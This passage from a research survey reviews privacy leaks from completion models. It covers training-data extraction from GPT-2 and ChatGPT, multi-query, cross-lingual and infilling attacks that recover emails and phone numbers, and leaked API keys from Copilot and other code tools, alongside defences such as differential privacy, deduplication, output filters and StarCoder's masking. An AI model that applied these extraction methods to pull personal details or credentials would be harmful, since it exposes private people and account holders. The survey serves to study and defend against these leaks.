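The large gains come from replacing n-grams with neural networks, so they are weak evidence of how much private training harms the model. The last three rows are a better test and show no loss of accuracy, but users in the US picked the private model's suggestions 0.4 per cent less often. The initial training on public text may also have hidden some of the harm.

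The two Portuguese-language models show how much the privacy guarantee depends on the number of users. With only 0.8 million devices in Portugal, training had to reuse phones after as few as 54 rounds, compared with 909 in Brazil. The Brazilian model therefore had a much stronger guarantee, although it trained for nearly seven times as many rounds.

In 2026 Google changed the system again. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that trains Gboard models inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a server whose contents the operator cannot read. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues had identified this technology as a likely next step. Phones now upload their training text encrypted, and a key service lets only specified programs decrypt it. Google publishes those programs, so outsiders can check that they add the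 promised noise, whereas users of the earlier system had to trust Google's account of what its servers did.

Collecting the text first also lets the training program space out each phone's contributions. For one English model, no phone took part more than three times in 5,000 rounds, with at least 1,822 rounds between turns. In the earlier system, a phone could take part eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. When each phone contributes fewer times, the same privacy guarantee requires less noise.

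The new English model had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, that is an ε of roughly 4 instead of 7.5. Training took three weeks instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same.

With this change, typed text leaves the phone in encrypted form, whereas under the original design it never left. If an attacker broke the protected hardware, the noise in the finished model would not protect the uploaded messages. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions of the hardware have known security limitations.

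### VaultGemma and the cost of larger models

Keyboard models are tiny. Those of 2023 had 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, and Google has so far used its new system for models of up to 10 million. Developers of larger models object that differential privacy would reduce quality too much and require too much computing. Google's model card for VaultGemma, *vaultgemma 1b*, also refers to the "significant computational overhead" of private training.

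VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, is the best public test of that objection. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model from scratch with differential privacy, on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as its Gemma 2 models. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

That ε protects a much smaller unit than the keyboard's, though it looks stronger. A sequence is a few pages of text at most, and one person may have written thousands of them. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. For one short document repeated seven times, ε could reach 14, which allows a factor of 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna (*VaultGemma*, 2025) explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in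 a single sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. They say that protection per user would be better where developers can tell who wrote what, as they usually can with emails and chats.

Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation. It took about a million samples from the training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether the model produced the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even approximately, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some. Gemma 2 is the most useful comparison because Google had filtered its training data in the same way. The test did not cover shorter secrets or facts that a model might restate in other words.

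The cost in quality was substantial. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The first three rows come from the technical report. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which used FactScore, a measure of how many of the factual claims in a model's output are correct:

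| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Sinha and McKenna put private training about five years behind ordinary training. The newer factuality scores are somewhat more favorable, with VaultGemma keeping about four-fifths of Gemma 3's score and doing at least as well as GPT-2. But on HellaSwag, the test closest to sentence completion, VaultGemma scores below even GPT-2. Private training may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also has a newer design and training method.

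Training also took a lot of computing. VaultGemma, a model of only a billion parameters, was trained on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each of 100,000 updates. That comes to some 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the data. Large batches dilute the noise, so Sinha and McKenna advise developers to train a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than they would without differential privacy. A company that follows this advice gives up the larger, more capable model it could have trained with the same computing. Accepting a higher ε helps less and less unless the developer also adds computing or data.

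These results support the objection for general-purpose models trained from scratch, but not for keyboards, where private models work about as well as ordinary ones. Many completion tools fall between the two, because their developers start with a model trained on public text and fine-tune it on a smaller set of users' messages or code. Since VaultGemma, Google has moved toward private fine-tuning. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presents a method for privately fine-tuning Gemma models on a company's own data, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the idea to a code completion model.

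The VaultGemma report warns that private fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, because the original model may already have memorised personal details about people in the public text it was trained on. A company that privately fine-tunes a model on its customers' messages still gets a guarantee for those messages, provided they were not also in the original training data.

Having too few customers may be a bigger problem for a small company than the price of computing. Google can draw 6,500 phones from a pool of millions, and even its pool of 0.8 million devices in Portugal gave one of its weakest privacy guarantees. A company with 2,000 customers would have to use each customer's text far more often, or add so much noise that the model learned little from any of them.

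## From 2020: larger models and the personal details they repeat

By 2020, developers were training their largest completion models on text from the public web. Many people whose personal information appeared in that text had never used such a model and did not know their details were in its training data.

Researchers also began asking what an outsider could extract from a finished model without knowing what to look for. A canary test can't answer this, because it checks only whether the model has retained a secret that the tester planted.

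### What GPT-2 had memorised

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues studied this question in GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 GB of text from web pages linked on Reddit. The model showed little sign of overfitting, since its loss was only about 10 per cent lower on the training text than on new text.

The researchers first generated 600,000 passages of 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) each. They generated a third of them with no prompt and a third from a few words of web text. For the rest, they made the first 20 tokens more random than usual to vary the openings more.

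To pick out the copied passages, they then compared the probability GPT-2 gave each passage with a second measure of predictability, such as the probability from a smaller model or the passage's compressed file size. They needed the second measure because GPT-2 also gives high probabilities to text that repeats one phrase over and over. A passage that GPT-2 predicted easily but that compressed badly was a likely copy.

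They used six such rankings on each of the three kinds of passage to choose 1,800 passages, then searched for them online and had OpenAI check them against the training data. Of these, 604 contained memorised text. For the best combination of ranking and passage type, 67 of the 100 chosen passages did.

Much of this text was harmless, such as news headlines, software licences and error logs. But 46 passages named individuals outside the news, and 32 gave contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. About 13 per cent of the memorised passages contained names or contact details, according to *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021). One passage gave a man's work address, email address, phone number and fax number, which a web search found on only six pages.

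The widely quoted estimate that at least 0.1 per cent of GPT-2's output contains long copied strings comes from the 604 passages. The estimate covers copied text of every kind, and it is a loose lower bound because the researchers examined only 1,800 of the 600,000 passages. They found a private person's contact details in 16 passages, which puts the rate at one in 37,500 or higher. At one in 37,500, a service that generated a million passages would give out such details about 27 times.

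GPT-2 also combined memorised details into false statements. One passage it generated described a real murder but gave the killer the name of someone who had died in an unrelated crime. Masking names in the training text would help prevent this kind of harm, which a search for exact copies can miss.

### Size, repetition and prompt length

Small differences in a prompt greatly changed what GPT-2 reproduced. It continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, and "pi is 3.14159" with 799.

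Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured such effects systematically in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They took passages from a model's training text, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens, and checked whether it reproduced those 50 exactly. Their main tests used four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public 825 GB text collection.

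A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of training passages that the model reproduced by 19 percentage points. Larger models are also better at guessing text they have not seen, so the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Most of GPT-Neo's success therefore came from having seen the passages in training.

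Longer prompts had a similar effect. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33 per cent of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent after 450. A test that uses short prompts can therefore miss text that a model has memorised, and someone who already has most of a document can extract more than someone who doesn't.

These percentages are far higher than they would be for typical training text, because the researchers chose many passages that the Pile repeats. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the same model reproduced the ending 7 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-2.

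Repetition had the largest effect. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let models generate text freely and counted how often they reproduced training text. A string that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. In one model, doubling the number of passes over the data also roughly tripled the amount of copied text, for both rare and common strings.

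Repetition within a single page can be enough for a model to reproduce text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found a page that listed many web addresses, some repeatedly. Of the addresses they tested, the largest GPT-2 model could produce every one that appeared at least 33 times on the page. The smallest model, with about a twelfth of the parameters, produced none of them from the same prompt.

Size predicts how much a model repeats less reliably when models have different training data. Carlini, Lee and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models trained on a collection that overlaps with the Pile and had its duplicates removed. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. This may be due to careful preparation of the data or to differences between the two collections.

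### Removing duplicates

If models mostly reproduce repeated text, developers can reduce copying by keeping only one copy of each passage. Kandpal and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on an ordinary web collection and the other on a version without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the first model produced 1,427,212 different strings from its training data and the second produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Earlier work had found that removing duplicates did not make models worse at predicting text.

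The method works less well on the most repeated passages. Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested models trained on the same collection and found that removing exact duplicates cut the share of passages reproduced from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent for text with fewer than 35 copies, but did not help for text with more than about 100. They suspect that the software missed copies with small differences, which are common when a passage appears hundreds of times.

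Deduplication and masking deal with different problems. Deduplication can remove quoted copies of Maria Keller's message to the shop, including the phrase "the only vet in Marlowby", which a detector might not recognise as personal. But it will not remove a phone number that she writes in 200 otherwise different messages, because the repeated part is much shorter than 50 tokens. Masking can remove that number everywhere, provided the detector finds it.

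Deduplication can remove more text if it runs after masking. Two form letters that differ only in the customer's name become identical once a detector has masked the names, and deduplication can then remove one of them. Neither step removes a card number that occurs once and that the detector misses, although a model is much less likely to reproduce such a number than one repeated in its training data.

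### Getting training text out of ChatGPT

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), researchers spent $200 on queries to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and extracted more than 10,000 different passages of its training text. The passages included personal information about dozens of people. ChatGPT had seemed less likely than GPT-2 to recite web pages, because OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, while GPT-2 continued whatever text it received.

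More than 93 per cent of the memorised strings appeared only once in the output. Because the search rarely found the same string twice, many more probably remain, and the researchers expected to find far more with a larger budget.

The model produced this text only after prompts made it depart from its usual conversational behaviour. Conversational training had made the memorised text harder to detect but had not removed it from the parameters. A developer who politely asks a chatbot for someone's phone number is therefore mainly testing its conversational training.

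### The case that leak counts are too high

Other researchers doubt that models remember as many personal details as such work suggests. Kandpal and colleagues found that standard methods for recognising memorised output did little better than chance on strings that occur only once in the training data, and Carlini, Lee and colleagues concluded that models of the sizes they tested rarely memorise such strings.

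Luo and colleagues ran several tests, including the one described in the first section, in which most correct email addresses followed strong hints in the prompt. In another, they gave models a person's name and asked for the email address, using six wordings. Their largest model answered correctly 172 times, or in 0.06 per cent of attempts. Of those answers, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of them closely based on the person's name.

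Next they asked for lists of email addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone. In about 328 million tokens of output, only about 0.3 per cent of the addresses and numbers matched real ones, and the output included generic addresses beginning with "info@". Finally, they tried eight methods of membership inference on text containing email addresses. The methods scored between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

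Luo and colleagues compared the probabilities that the largest model gave to real personal details from its training text with those it gave to a control set from outside that text. Both rose in almost the same way as the hints in the prompt grew stronger. If memorisation were widespread, the training details should have had clearly higher probabilities.

If a model works out an address from a name and an employer, masking that address in the training text would not have prevented the disclosure. A developer who counts the answer as a memorisation failure would improve the detector for sensitive fields, even though the detector did not cause the disclosure.

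In *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies containing personal details, trained them to follow instructions and then tried to extract the details through chat. Models that had memorised the biographies better word for word did not necessarily leak more. Models that were better at using the information they had learned leaked more, even when they were smaller. A test of exact copying can therefore overstate or understate the privacy risk from a chatbot.

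The controls used by Luo and colleagues can undercount memorised email addresses. Many people's addresses resemble their names, and the controls exclude such addresses even when the model has memorised them. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not study specialised attacks or personal details introduced by fine-tuning, but other experiments cover both.

### Attackers who ask more than once

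*PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) measured how much persistence helps an attacker. The researchers tried to extract the email addresses of people outside Enron from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters whose training data included the Enron emails. An existing test set listed 3,333 such people, but 30 email domains accounted for almost half of them, so an attacker could guess many addresses from a few examples. The researchers kept one person per domain and dropped unclear names. They set aside 64 people as examples for the attacker, which left 308 targets.

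| What the attacker knows | Best single query | Many queries |
|---|---|---|
| The target's name | 2.6% | 14.0% (256 queries) |
| The name, and other people's names and addresses | 8.1% | 23.4% (440) |
| The name, and text that preceded other people's addresses | 8.8% | 28.9% (768) |
| The text that preceded the target's own address | 15.6% | 39.0% (256) |

The finding that stronger attacks extract up to five times as much comes from the rise from 2.6 to 14.0 per cent. However, the 2.6 per cent baseline is low. Both figures come from random sampling, in which the model does not always choose its most likely answer. When the model always chose its most likely answer, the best prompt containing only a name extracted 3.9 per cent of the addresses, and 14.0 per cent is about three and a half times that.

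The right answer only had to appear once among all the attempts, so an attacker would still need to pick it out. Repeated attempts also give a model more chances to guess a predictable address. Using one person per domain made guessing harder but did not rule it out. The results show that a single query underestimates what an attacker can obtain, but not how much of it the model had memorised.

### Biographies inserted at random

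The Hubble experiment by Wei and colleagues better separates memory from guesswork because it inserted invented biographies into the training data at random and left others out. Each biography gave nine attributes, including name, nationality, birthday and a random identification code. The inserted and omitted biographies contain the same kinds of hints, so a difference in results between the two groups must come from training.

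When 100 billion tokens of training text included 16 copies of a biography, the model with 8 billion parameters could supply missing details almost every time if the attacker already had enough of the others. Attackers who knew less did worse, and the model retained some kinds of detail better than others. The researchers also inserted chats under random usernames. Matching a username to the right personality among ten candidates was difficult but sometimes possible, even though no message stated the personality outright.

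Hubble also supports the sceptics on text that occurs only once. For passages from little-known books, a standard membership test on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 0.54 after one copy, hardly better than guessing. It scored 0.73 after 16 copies and nearly 1 after 64. Researchers therefore disagree over leak counts partly because they test different details. Luo and colleagues drew their details from a huge web collection without controlling how often each one occurred, and most were probably rare.

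### Prompts in another language

Developers often test for leaks in the language of the training text. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) examined what such tests miss in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They collected the English web text that preceded 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers, and translated it into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They searched the web for 200 translations of each kind and found no copies, so the models had probably never seen the translated text.

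The table gives the number of correct details from two of the seven models. GPT-J learned mostly from English, while Llama 3.2 learned from several languages:

| Detail | Llama 3.2 3B, English prompt | Llama 3.2 3B, French prompt | GPT-J, English prompt | GPT-J, French prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handle | 548 | 492 | 1,020 | 426 |
| Email address | 329 | 195 | 726 | 121 |
| Phone number | 388 | 111 | 495 | 18 |

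Some of these answers may be guesses. Handles survived translation best, and Nazare and colleagues note that handles often appear near a matching username, which a translation would keep. Phone numbers are harder to guess, and most of them did not survive translation. But Llama 3.2 still produced 111 phone numbers from French prompts, which is hard to explain without memorisation unless the passages contained similar numbers.

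Changing the wording reduced leaks more than changing the language. When given English paraphrases of the passages, the models produced only a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses as with the original wording. With paraphrases in another language, they produced about a tenth as many as with the original. An attacker who remembers only the gist of a document can therefore extract far fewer of these details than one who has the exact text.

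The translation results give developers a reason not to rely on blocking English requests for personal details. Masking a phone number before training protects it from requests in any language, provided no other copy remains in the training text.

### Models that fill gaps

Most completion models generate text from left to right. Diffusion language models start with a text full of gaps and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. This makes them useful to an attacker who has a document with the personal details blacked out.

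Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two such models on 10,000 Enron emails, with five passes over the data. They trained on the original emails, then masked the addresses and phone numbers in copies and had the models fill the gaps. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-2, an ordinary left-to-right model of similar size, for comparison:

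| Model and attack | Email addresses recovered |
|---|---|
| LLaDA (diffusion) before fine-tuning, filling gaps | 1.4% |
| LLaDA after fine-tuning, with only the text before the address | 16.3% |
| LLaDA after fine-tuning, filling gaps | 40.5% |
| LLaMA-2 after fine-tuning, with only the text before the address | 35.9% |
| LLaMA-2 after fine-tuning, choosing the best of 16 guesses | 49.9% |

The results in the first and third rows counter much of the sceptical case, at least for fine-tuned models. The hints in the emails were the same before and after fine-tuning, yet recovery rose from 1.4 to 40.5 per cent. For phone numbers, it rose from 0.3 to 28.9 per cent. Guessing from the surrounding text cannot explain such large increases.

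Gap-filling models are not necessarily the greater risk. In the last row, the attacker recovered more from LLaMA-2 than from LLaDA by having LLaMA-2 propose 16 addresses from the text before the gap and keeping the one that best fitted the text after it. But tests that give a diffusion model only the preceding text, the way developers test ordinary models, would have missed more than half of what LLaDA could reveal.

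The experiment also shows the danger of masking emails only after a model has trained on them. If an organisation trains on its original emails and masks only the copies it releases, anyone with a copy has the exact prompt needed to recover the masked details.

### How far this applies to private messages

The low rates that Luo and colleagues measured are hard to apply to a model fine-tuned on a company's mail, for the reason given in the first section. In Hubble, 16 copies among 100 billion tokens meant one copy for about every 6 billion tokens. If 10,000 emails average 300 tokens, a model trained only on them processes each email once every 3 million tokens, about 2,000 times as often. That figure overstates the difference in risk, because fine-tuning usually changes the parameters in smaller steps, but even a detail that occurs in a single email gets far more weight than it would in training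 on web text.

Fine-tuning also comes at the end of training. When Wei and colleagues inserted their texts only in the final quarter of training, the model memorised more than when they spread the same texts throughout. Nakka and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were more vulnerable to extraction than models with only their original training.

A researcher who tests a fine-tuned model for leaks still has to check that they come from the new data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), for example, the researchers first confirmed that the base models did not already produce the email addresses they were testing for.

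The high rates in fine-tuning experiments do not apply to every attacker either. Wang and Asokan assumed an attacker who has the exact text around each missing detail. Anyone can find that text for a public web page, but a stranger seldom has it for a private email. The recipient, a colleague or someone with a leaked or redacted copy may well have it. The people best able to extract details about a company's customers may therefore be those who already have some of the correspondence.

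Private text usually contains fewer copies of each passage than the web, which makes leaks less likely, but each leak can do more damage. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues chose GPT-2 partly because its training text was already public, so anything they extracted was available elsewhere. A customer's message may exist only within the company and in the customer's own mailbox.

Later training does not reliably remove personal details. After Wang and Asokan further trained the LLaDA model that had learned the Enron emails on ordinary chatbot exchanges, it revealed fewer email addresses but about as many phone numbers as before.

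## From 2021: credentials and contact details in code completion tools

In 2021, GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released Copilot, an add-on for code editors that suggests the next lines of a program. It first ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on public code from GitHub. Amazon later released a similar tool, CodeWhisperer.

Outsiders have tested code completion tools for leaks more than other completion products, partly because anyone can install one and type into it. Only Google could test Smart Compose by planting canaries in private mail. Code tools learn largely from public files, so an outsider can search GitHub for whatever a tool suggests.

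Leaked credentials (passwords and access keys) are also easy to recognise in code, because many online services issue keys in a fixed format. Programmers are supposed to store keys separately but often write them into the code. Research from 2019, which Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories (project folders), with thousands of new credentials appearing every day.

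### 900 files with the keys removed

In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether completion tools reveal such keys. They chose 18 kinds of credential, for services such as cloud computing, messaging and payments, and worked out the format of each from ten sample keys. They then searched GitHub for files containing strings in those formats, discarded false matches and drew 50 files at random for each kind, 900 in total. About two-thirds of the files were in JavaScript, PHP or Python.

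In each file they deleted the first key, along with the rest of its line, and asked the tool to complete the line. They also removed any other keys they detected, so that the tool could not copy one from elsewhere in the file. Copilot could offer up to ten suggestions per file and CodeWhisperer only one. Many suggestions were not keys at all, so the researchers applied four filters in turn:

1. The format filter kept only strings with the right prefix, length and characters.
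2. The entropy filter removed strings with too little variety. It used H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the share of the string made up of the character c. Twelve Xs and four Bs, for example, give 0.81 bits per character. The average was 4.46, and the filter removed anything below 2.34.
3. The pattern filter removed strings with obvious sequences, such as four identical characters in a row.
4. The word filter removed strings containing common words of four or more letters, most often "EXAMPLE".

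The filters removed two-thirds of Copilot's suggestions. The researchers then searched GitHub for the strings that remained. They tested Copilot and CodeWhisperer in the summer of 2023, and two open code models and two chatbots in early 2024:

| Tool | Suggestions | Passed the filters | Found on GitHub | The deleted key | A different key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 | 200 | 103 | 97 |
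| CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Code Llama | 194 | 100 | 24 | 11 | 13 |
| Stable Code | 70 | 52 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemini | 551 | 445 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| ChatGPT | 353 | 96 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Of the strings that passed the filters, 7.4 per cent for Copilot and 14 per cent for CodeWhisperer also exist in public code. The first version of the study, *Do Not Give Away My Secrets* (2023), gives at least 3.6 and 5.4 per cent (97 and 7 strings). Those counts match the last column, so the lower percentages seem to leave out every case in which a tool restored the deleted key.

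Restoring the deleted key is good evidence of memorisation, but it revealed nothing new to the researchers, who already had the file. The 97 different keys were closer to a real leak, because an attacker could obtain them without having seen the files they came from. When the researchers wrote their own short prompts instead, 8 of Copilot's 781 suggestions were keys they could find on GitHub, so an attacker may not need a leaked file.

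### Invented keys and memorised keys

A string that passes all four filters may still be made up. Once a model has learned that a certain kind of key has a fixed prefix followed by 35 random characters, it can generate any number of strings in that format. When the researchers told the chatbots the prefix and length of each key, 81 per cent of Gemini's suggestions passed the filters, but only 2 per cent of those appeared on GitHub.

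A match on GitHub is much stronger evidence. A Google key has 35 variable characters, each with 64 possible values, which allows 2²¹⁰ combinations. Even if GitHub held a billion such keys, a random key would match one of them less than once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. But a match shows only that the string appears in public code, and the key may never have given access to a real account.

Huang and colleagues tried three kinds of key, all for testing payment software without real money. Two keys worked, both samples from the documentation of the payment company Stripe. Five of the six tools produced one of them and four produced the other, probably because many programmers had copied them from the documentation. For ethical reasons the researchers did not try keys for live payments, so it is unknown how many of the other matches were working keys.

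The figure of 2,702 therefore counts strings that look like keys, and only a small part of them are confirmed leaks. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a review from November 2026, still uses the larger number, stating that commercial completion tools exposed "thousands" of credentials from training code, at least two of them still valid. The evidence supports 218 matches with public code for Copilot and CodeWhisperer together, and the two valid keys were Stripe's samples.

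Some of the 2,502 unconfirmed Copilot strings may still be real, because GitHub's search covers only the current main version of each repository. A programmer who notices a key in a file will probably delete it, which removes it from the search results but not from a model that has already trained on it. The key may still work unless the programmer also cancels it. This test would count such a key as unconfirmed. It would also count a harmless sample key from a manual as confirmed.

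### Personal details from Codex and Copilot

Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023), in *CodexLeaks*, looked for personal details in the output of Codex, which OpenAI also offered separately from Copilot. They wrote 512 short prompts that called for a personal detail, such as a phone number or a diagnosis, and collected five outputs for each. They then narrowed down the 2,560 outputs in three steps:

- A membership inference method, which used the probabilities that Codex gave its own output, kept 1,443.
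- A GitHub search kept the 124 with between 1 and 100 matches, because a string that appears in more places is unlikely to be private.
- Two of the researchers read those 124 outputs and the matching files, and confirmed 43 leaks.

Niu and colleagues report leaks from about 8 per cent of prompts, or 1.7 per cent of outputs. They may have missed some, because in trials on three open code models the membership method wrongly discarded 11 to 28 per cent of the outputs that did come from training data.

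The leak rate was 28 per 1,000 outputs for identifying details such as email addresses, 8 for private facts such as medical records and 6 for secrets such as passwords. The researchers attribute the low rate for secrets to a GitHub service that warns programmers about keys in their code. Birth dates had the highest rate, at 77 per 1,000, but they are easy to match by chance because a century has only about 36,500 dates and GitHub holds far more files.

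Of the 43 leaks, 13 concerned the person in the prompt and 30 concerned someone else, often a person listed in the same file. The researchers suspect that blocking exact copies causes the model to produce a line next to the memorised one instead. But they did not compare Codex with and without such a block, and many prompts contained only a common first name, for which there was no single right answer. When they reported their findings, GitHub pointed to its procedure for removing content from the site but did not address the leaks from the model.

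A year later, in *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had Copilot produce GitHub usernames and then an email address and location for each. They checked the results against the users' public profiles. Of 2,704 usernames, 2,173 belonged to real accounts. Copilot gave the right email address for 54 of the 712 users who displayed one (7.6 per cent). Of the 1,109 users who displayed a location, it got 100 exactly right and 214 partly right.

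These results are weaker evidence of memorisation than a matching key, because Cheng and colleagues did not measure how often a model would be right by guessing. GitHub has so many users that an invented username may well be taken. Luo and colleagues found that many email addresses are guessable too. A location counted as partly right if the model's answer contained the profile's or the reverse, so "China" would partly match a profile that gives "Beijing, China". In their abstract, the researchers call all 314 locations physical addresses, but a profile may name only a city or a country. Accounts created after Copilot's training could have served as a control group.

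### Filters on what the tools suggest

Copilot has an optional filter that checks each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code against public code on GitHub, and hides matches and near matches. CodeWhisperer has a similar option. When Huang and colleagues repeated their test with these filters on, CodeWhisperer's results hardly changed. For Copilot, the number of strings that looked like keys fell from 2,702 to 1,396, and the share of them found on GitHub fell from about 7 to about 5 per cent.

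The researchers call this a small decline and conclude that the filter is not an effective defence. The effect appears larger in their figures, because the total the percentage is taken from also fell by half, to 1,396. Five per cent of that is about 70 confirmed keys, compared with 200 without the filter. Part of the drop came from Copilot making fewer suggestions overall, roughly 4,800 instead of 8,127.

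The filter worked better on deleted keys, which fell from 103 to about 28, than on different keys, which fell from 97 to about 42. This fits the filter's design, because when Copilot puts a memorised key into another program, the surrounding code no longer matches the original file and the filter has less to recognise.

Other filters look for sensitive formats. Cheng and colleagues found that Copilot blocked suggestions containing both an @ sign and a full stop, as email addresses do, but that attackers could easily evade the rule. Format checks suit keys better. Huang and colleagues suggest running their own four filters on a tool's output, which would have blocked all 2,702 strings. Most of those strings were probably made up, but withholding a made-up key does a programmer little harm. The main drawback is the extra computation, since the tool has to check every suggestion while the user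 is typing. Like Smart Reply's answer list, an output filter also leaves the secret in the model.

### Masking the training code for StarCoder

Developers can avoid that problem by removing keys before training. BigCode, an open research collaboration, did this for StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter code model it released in 2023. For an earlier model, described in *SantaCoder* (2023), BigCode used pattern rules, which worked fairly well for email and IP addresses but less well for keys. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) explains that commercial detectors were not good enough either, so the project trained its own.

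According to *StarCoder* (2023), BigCode paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to mark sensitive fields in 12,000 code files. They marked 22,950 fields, but only 308 were keys. To get more examples, the developers used two early detectors to label another 18,000 files. They kept a suspected key or password only if a word such as "auth" or "pwd" appeared shortly before it. Training the final detector on these extra files before the hand-marked ones raised its recall for keys from 53 to 81 per cent.

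The table compares the final detector with the pattern rules, which covered only three kinds of field:

| Field | Detector: recall | Detector: precision | Rules: recall | Rules: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Name | 97% | 86% | – | – |
| Password | 96% | 71% | – | – |
| IP address | 94% | 90% | 88% | 71% |
| Key | 81% | 62% | 49% | 4% |
| Username | 75% | 52% | – | – |

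The pattern rules had a precision of 4 per cent, raising about 27 false alarms for every real key they found. The trained detector was far better but still missed almost one key in five. The test files contained only 118 keys, so the detector's true recall could be several percentage points higher or lower. The developers did not use the detector to mask usernames because it often mistook other parts of a program for them.

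They replaced names, email addresses, keys and passwords with typed tags, and IP addresses with made-up ones. To reduce false alarms, they made the software ignore names without a space, keys shorter than nine characters and keys that did not look random. The recall figures appear to come from before these changes, so the finished pipeline may have missed more sensitive data.

Masking 815 GB of code took 800 GPU-hours, about 0.25 per cent of the time needed to train StarCoder. Measuring how many leaks the masking prevented is harder, because it would require training a second StarCoder on the unmasked code and running the same extraction tests on both models.

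Other developers have reused the detector and the masked code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes applying the unchanged detector to other sources, such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and using it on usernames too. IBM used the detector for the models in *Granite Code Models* (2024). *EngGPT2* (2026) reports training a model partly on StarCoder's masked code. Reuse saves work but also passes on mistakes, since a key that the detector missed in 2023 can still be in the training text of a 2026 model.

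### Extraction tests in 2026

Newer models still reveal personal details in coding tasks. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three GPT models and two DeepSeek models. They asked each model to write a program and then test cases that required sample names, addresses or passwords. The GPT models refused 39 per cent of the requests and the DeepSeek models 31 per cent. Even so, the researchers confirmed 17.6 real personal details per 1,000 requested test cases from the GPT models and 13.3 from the DeepSeek models.

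To confirm a detail, the researchers searched GitHub for it and read the matching files to rule out fictitious examples. On average, 302 details from each GPT model matched GitHub, but they accepted only 106 after reading the files. They accepted about 9 of 61 names and 8 of 10 secret keys, so a match on GitHub is much better evidence for a key than for a name.

The method may have counted some details copied from the prompts as memorised. The prompts included realistic samples, some from leaks that the researchers had confirmed in earlier runs, and a model could repeat such a sample without having memorised it. In a comparison without the samples, the number of confirmed details fell from 99 to about 63. Copying may not explain the whole drop, because realistic samples can also prompt a model to produce details it has memorised.

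Ge and colleagues also tried the CodexLeaks method on the newer models. Identifying details appeared in 16 of every 1,000 responses, compared with 28 in the original test of Codex. Secrets appeared in about 6 of every 1,000 responses in both tests. The two teams' procedures differed somewhat, but there is no sign in these results that secrets have become harder to extract.

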